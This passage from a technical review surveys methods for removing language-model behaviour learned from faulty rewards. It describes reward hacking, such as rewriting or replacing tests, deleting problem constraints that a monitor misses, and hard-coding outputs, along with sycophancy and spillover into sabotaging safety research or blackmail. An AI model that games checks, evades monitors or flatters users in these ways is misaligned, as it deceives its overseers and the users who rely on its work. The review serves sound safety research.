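| Chen and colleagues | Facts about people and books | Weights | Less of the correct answer in the response, with tools available | Used to train the agent not to disclose facts |
| Lin and colleagues | Facts about invented authors | Weights | Lower word overlap with correct answers | None |
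| Wang and colleagues | Medical questions and answers | Weights and memory | Lower accuracy and a weaker membership attack | None |
| Ye and colleagues | States, trajectories, tasks, environments and questions | Memory and prompt | Avoidance of the target, or more steps | None; rewards go into memory |

The forgotten material in these studies never came from reinforcement learning, so they don't show how easily a behavior learned from reward returns when an agent reads a note or runs a search.

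Supporters of weight changes, such as Shi and Wang, say that these changes last longer than prompts, and in their tests a prompt was much less effective than GiRPO. Ye and colleagues got much better results from prompts in the same simulated household, but they used larger models, optimized instructions and repeated attempts. They did not test any weight-changing method, arguing that such methods act on general knowledge rather than on behavior in a particular environment. GiRPO, however, does change behavior in a particular environment, and no study has yet compared it with their optimized prompts on the same model.

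The results with tools weaken the claim that forgetting lasts when it is done by changing a model's weights. An unlearned model can keep its new weights and still give the old answer as soon as a customer connects it to a search engine. Prompts have the opposite weakness, because they suppress an ability without removing it from the model. This is an advantage when a restriction is temporary or a request may turn out to be mistaken, since the operator can restore the old behavior by removing the instruction.

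Deleting a memory can accomplish more than prompting, although the two are often grouped together because both take little compute and leave the weights unchanged. If a customer's address entered the system only as a stored note, and nobody has trained the model on her sessions, the weights never contained it. Deleting the note and everything derived from it then removes the address itself and leaves no instruction that could reveal it. This works only if the operator tracks which notes came from which records and doesn't train on the agent's sessions before the deletion request arrives.

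## Removing behavior that language models learned from reward

Language models can also learn unintended habits by exploiting a faulty reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests, and one rewarded for pleasing users may learn to tell them what they want to hear, a habit called *sycophancy*.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the sibling models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same multi-step tasks with tools, and linked reinforcement learning to substantially more reward hacking. Reward hacking is also hard to avoid by adjusting the training method. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted grid worlds from safety research on control agents, and found that hacking persisted with models of up to 14 billion parameters, different prompts and finer credit assignment. Developers have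 therefore turned to the saved weights, the reward, the data and the prompts the model trains on.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

The quickest way to remove a learned behavior is to restore a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's weights, from before the behavior appeared. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

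*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

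OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing which change was at fault. It suspected several, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. A rollback also meets the retraining standard for everything in the update, since the restored weights never depended on it. But it removes the update's useful parts too, in this case work on memory and fresher data. Ratings and conversations that a company collects while the faulty model is running can still enter later training.

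A rollback restores the earlier model without improving it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced further changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, so the company evidently did not think the rollback was enough. OpenAI's later account describes the restored version as more balanced but gives no sycophancy scores for either version. At the time, OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

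Choosing the right checkpoint is harder when the habit develops gradually. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes three phases in a model that learns to rewrite its tests: it tries to hack and fails, goes back to solving problems legitimately, and then hacks successfully. A developer who picks a checkpoint from the middle phase gets a model that behaves well but may soon hack if training continues under the same reward.

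*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that good behavior can hide a predisposition. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It returns two files, one with the solution and one with the test, and earns a reward if the test passes. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the problem to an easier one or replacing the test with one that accepts anything. The researchers separately check whether the model solved the original problem.

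Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2 percent (fewer than 200) contained hacks. Their hacking rate was still close to zero after this training, but reinforcement learning raised it to more than 96 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers removed the hacking examples from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the rate stayed near zero. The two checkpoints would have been hard to tell apart by behavior alone before reinforcement learning.

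### Retraining without the faulty reward or data

With those few examples removed, the model also solved about 78 percent of the problems in the real task, more than with any other remedy in the study. But clean examples are not enough when the reward itself reinforces the exploit. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any imitation stage still learned to hack.

OpenAI had to deal with both the reward and the data when its models began to mention goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

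The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. That concentration helped OpenAI find the cause. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Some of the model's own answers also went into the examples that later models were trained to imitate, so the habit of mentioning goblins could spread to models that were never trained on the reward.

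OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, along with a command that lets users delete it. The published account has no figures for a model trained entirely after the reward and data were fixed, so it gives stronger evidence that the reward caused the behavior than that these fixes remove it.

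When developers can't repair an environment, they can penalize hacks instead. Khalifa and colleagues gave a hack a reward of $1 - p$, with penalties $p$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, and the model kept improving at the real task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training environment, the share of apparently successful solutions that were hacks fell from 38 to 15 percent.

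A partial penalty has a weakness under GRPO. Suppose half of eight attempts at a hard problem hack the test, the other half fail, and none solves the problem. With $p = 0.75$, the hacks earn 0.25 and the failures 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.125, so each hack has an advantage of

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.125}{0.125} = +1.$$

Without a penalty, the advantage would also be $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a partial penalty has no effect on problems the model can't yet solve. The penalties probably worked in Countdown-Code because the model could solve most of the problems honestly.

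They also depended on reliable detection. In this environment, comparing the returned files with the originals is enough to reveal a hack. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment with a monitor that recognized only one kind of hack, replacing the test with a trivial one. Penalizing that hack eliminated it, but Qwen3-8B learned another that the monitor did not detect. In about 26 percent of its attempts, it deleted the rule that each number may appear only once.

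### Confining the exploit to removable weights

Ward and colleagues propose a method, GRAFT, that uses the same imperfect monitor without changing the reward. Before training, they add two sets of extra neurons to the model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, and freeze the original weights. Both adapters are active while the model attempts a task. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both of them. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with double strength. With $g_\tau$ for the update that attempt $\tau$ would cause in the adapter concerned, the two updates are proportional to

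$$\text{retain:}\ \sum_{\text{unflagged}} g_\tau, \qquad \text{forget:}\ \sum_{\text{unflagged}} g_\tau + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} g_\tau.$$

The developer also trains the retain adapter alone on a separate set of programming problems, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter, which the developer deletes after training.

With both adapters, Qwen3-8B replaced the test in up to 38 percent of its attempts. Without the forget adapter, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning. The drop in hacking depended on the monitor's labels, since when the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22 percent of its attempts.

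The method worked even though the monitor missed two kinds of hack, which would have updated both adapters. Those hacks never became common during training, probably because trivial tests already earned the full reward and other hacks could not earn more. If an undetected hack were easier than the detected one, the retain adapter could learn it too.

GRAFT, like a separate network for each temporary task, works only if the developer sets it up before training. The retain adapter learns from attempts that the forget adapter helped to produce, so GRAFT is not exact unlearning. Ward and colleagues also tried a version that imitates recorded runs instead of learning from reward. They used it to train a Qwen3-32B model on coding runs that included hacks. The model never hacked, even in response to prompts designed to provoke hacking, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly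 filtered runs.

### Further training against the behavior

A developer who discovers an unwanted habit after training can train the model further to behave differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy and reward hacking. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to improve a small open model, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

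The study measures success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

If a model scores 60 out of 100 on a benchmark before training and 70 afterward, it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The agents maximized the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

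The top method for each kind of misbehavior also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost all cases, to Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model probes another over several turns. Methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalize.

The agents reduced these habits but did not remove them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3 and 29.4 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Losing those gains is the main risk for a model that will be trained further, because in Countdown-Code, reinforcement learning fully restored hacking from a barely visible tendency.

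In a larger test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, the model reached 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is an impressive result for so little data, but the experiment doesn't isolate misbehavior learned through reinforcement learning. The tests on small open models have the same limitation, because those models' sycophancy could come from pretraining, imitation or reward.

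Further training directly changes a model's behavior only in situations that come up during that training, as with a corrected reward for a control agent. A coding agent may stop rewriting tests in short exercises but still do it in a long project, so developers need to test it on the kind of work in which rewriting tests originally earned reward.

### Changing how training frames the behavior

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the faulty reward or data in place and changes the instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked models for the unwanted behavior during training, such as writing code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They removed this request when using the models after training. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behavior and kept most of the skills they were meant to learn. Prompts that elicited the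 behavior more strongly before training worked better as inoculation.

A simple calculation can account for this. As in the earlier example of the household agent, suppose that the weights and the prompt contribute separately to the log-odds of a hack. A model hacks 5 percent of the time, and training continues until it hacks 95 percent of the time. The weights then have to raise the log-odds from −2.94 to +2.94, a change of 5.89. With a prompt that already makes the model hack 90 percent of the time, the log-odds start at +2.20, so the weights need to add only 0.75. After the developer removes the prompt, the model hacks

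$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.94 - 0.75}} \approx 10 \text{ percent}$$

of the time. Without inoculation, it would hack 95 percent of the time. If somebody puts a similar prompt back, the rate returns to 95 percent.

The calculation also fits evidence that inoculated models can still show the unwanted trait under some prompts. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that these models rarely showed the trait by default but did so readily when told "You are evil". Even an instruction to write secure code brought it out to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models also misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Both experiments trained models to imitate insecure code, so they don't show how often this happens after reinforcement learning.

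Inoculation prompting can also limit how far a bad behavior spreads. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies they tested for preventing this spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The inoculated models learned to hack, but their scores for wider misbehavior, such as blackmail or framing a colleague, were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Training on a repaired environment also prevented the spread.

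In this experiment, inoculation removed much of the further harm but not the hacking itself. It also has to happen during training, so a developer who notices the hacking later would need to repeat the reinforcement learning with the new prompt.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could inoculate a model before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. With four runs in one group and five in the other, a complete separation would happen by chance once in 126 cases. A change in what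 a model says about a behavior is therefore poor evidence of how the model will behave after later training.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed in other ways. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. In Countdown-Code, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking in normal use, but performance on the real task fell early in training and recovered only partly. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced hacking without eliminating it and left the model worse at the task than GRAFT did.

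### The size and location of the changes

If reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, its effects might be easy to reverse. Several studies found that most weights look the same before and after reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted 36 to 92 percent of weights as unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that most of the changes were in the intermediate layers after both kinds of training.

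*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Language models usually run in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, where a change to a weight $w$ is lost if it is smaller than roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate, one step of reinforcement learning changes the weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value. About 99 percent of weights look unchanged after each step, even though about 99 percent receive a nonzero gradient.

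*RL's Razor* confirms the explanation by repeating the same training in a 32-bit format. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were not sparse. The updates were also full-rank, so a developer could not remove them by canceling a small set of directions. A weight that looks unchanged in a lower-precision format may have moved by less than that format can record, and the weights that visibly changed contain useful skills as well as unwanted behaviors.

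Because each training step changes few of a model's 16-bit weights, a developer can save earlier versions for rollback by storing only the changes. For a seven-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky record the changes from one step in a 140-megabyte patch, while a full copy takes 14 gigabytes. A developer could therefore keep every version from a 400-step run in about 56 gigabytes plus the starting model, instead of 5.6 terabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky developed the patches to synchronize computers, not to undo training, but the patches restore the 16-bit weights exactly. Resuming training exactly would also require the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's state.

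*RL's Razor* uses a different measure of change to explain forgetting: the distance between a model's outputs before and after training. This distance, measured as the KL divergence on the new task, predicted lost skills with an $R^2$ of 0.96 in a small image experiment and 0.71 in language models. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor. The paper also proves that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the original among those that always earn the reward.

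That policy can include the exploit. Suppose a model solves a single problem honestly in 10 percent of its attempts and hacks the test in 5 percent. The policy closest to the original that always earns the reward keeps the rewarded attempts in their original proportions, so a third of its attempts would be hacks. In practice, the shift toward hacking can be much larger. The models in Countdown-Code started with almost no hacking, and some abandoned correct solutions as they learned to hack.

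A small average distance can also hide a large change in a few situations. If a model goes from hacking 0.1 percent of the time to 50 percent, but only on 1 percent of prompts, the average divergence is

$$0.01 \times \left(0.001 \ln \frac{0.001}{0.5} + 0.999 \ln \frac{0.999}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.007.$$

Neither *RL's Razor* nor the studies of sparsity tested removing a learned behavior, so the idea that behavior learned from reward is easier to undo remains a weak inference.

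### Which assumptions carry over from control agents

The methods for control agents rely on conditions that language-model training meets only in part:

| Assumption | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| Each run has a label for its environment | Usually, for the developer |
| The developer has stored the trajectories | Usually, although copies may have entered other datasets |
| The developer knows the reward | Yes, but not always what it encourages |
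| Environments are separable | Often not |
| Retraining is affordable | For a short final stage, but often not for a whole model |
| The behavior was absent before training | Often not |

In its search for the goblins, OpenAI compared stored outputs for the same task, checked how each reward had scored them, and looked through the data for later models. An outside company with only the weights could do none of this. Even someone who knows the reward formula may not know how well the model did the real task. Countdown-Code is unusual because a computer can check the true answer with little computation.

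Decremental reinforcement learning depends on separable environments because it protects the agent's behavior in every environment except the target. But a habit that a language model learns in one environment can spread to others during training. The goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, and models that learned to hack arithmetic tests went on to cheat on ordinary programming problems by a different method, writing the expected outputs directly into their code. Protecting the model's behavior on every task outside the faulty environment would therefore preserve some of the unwanted behavior.

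The amount of retraining needed depends on how far back the developer has to go. Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning took 24 steps, and repeating a stage of that length from a saved checkpoint is practical. But if the habit has entered the data for a new model, as it had with GPT-5.5, the developer may have to restart a much longer run or settle for an instruction in the prompt.

Retraining without the faulty reward also eliminates a behavior only if the model didn't show it before reinforcement learning. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the model already hacked 4.7 percent of the time before any reinforcement learning, so even a perfect retraining of that last stage could leave the rate unchanged. A developer who wants the model never to hack also has to look for hacking in the earlier training examples, or train against it directly.
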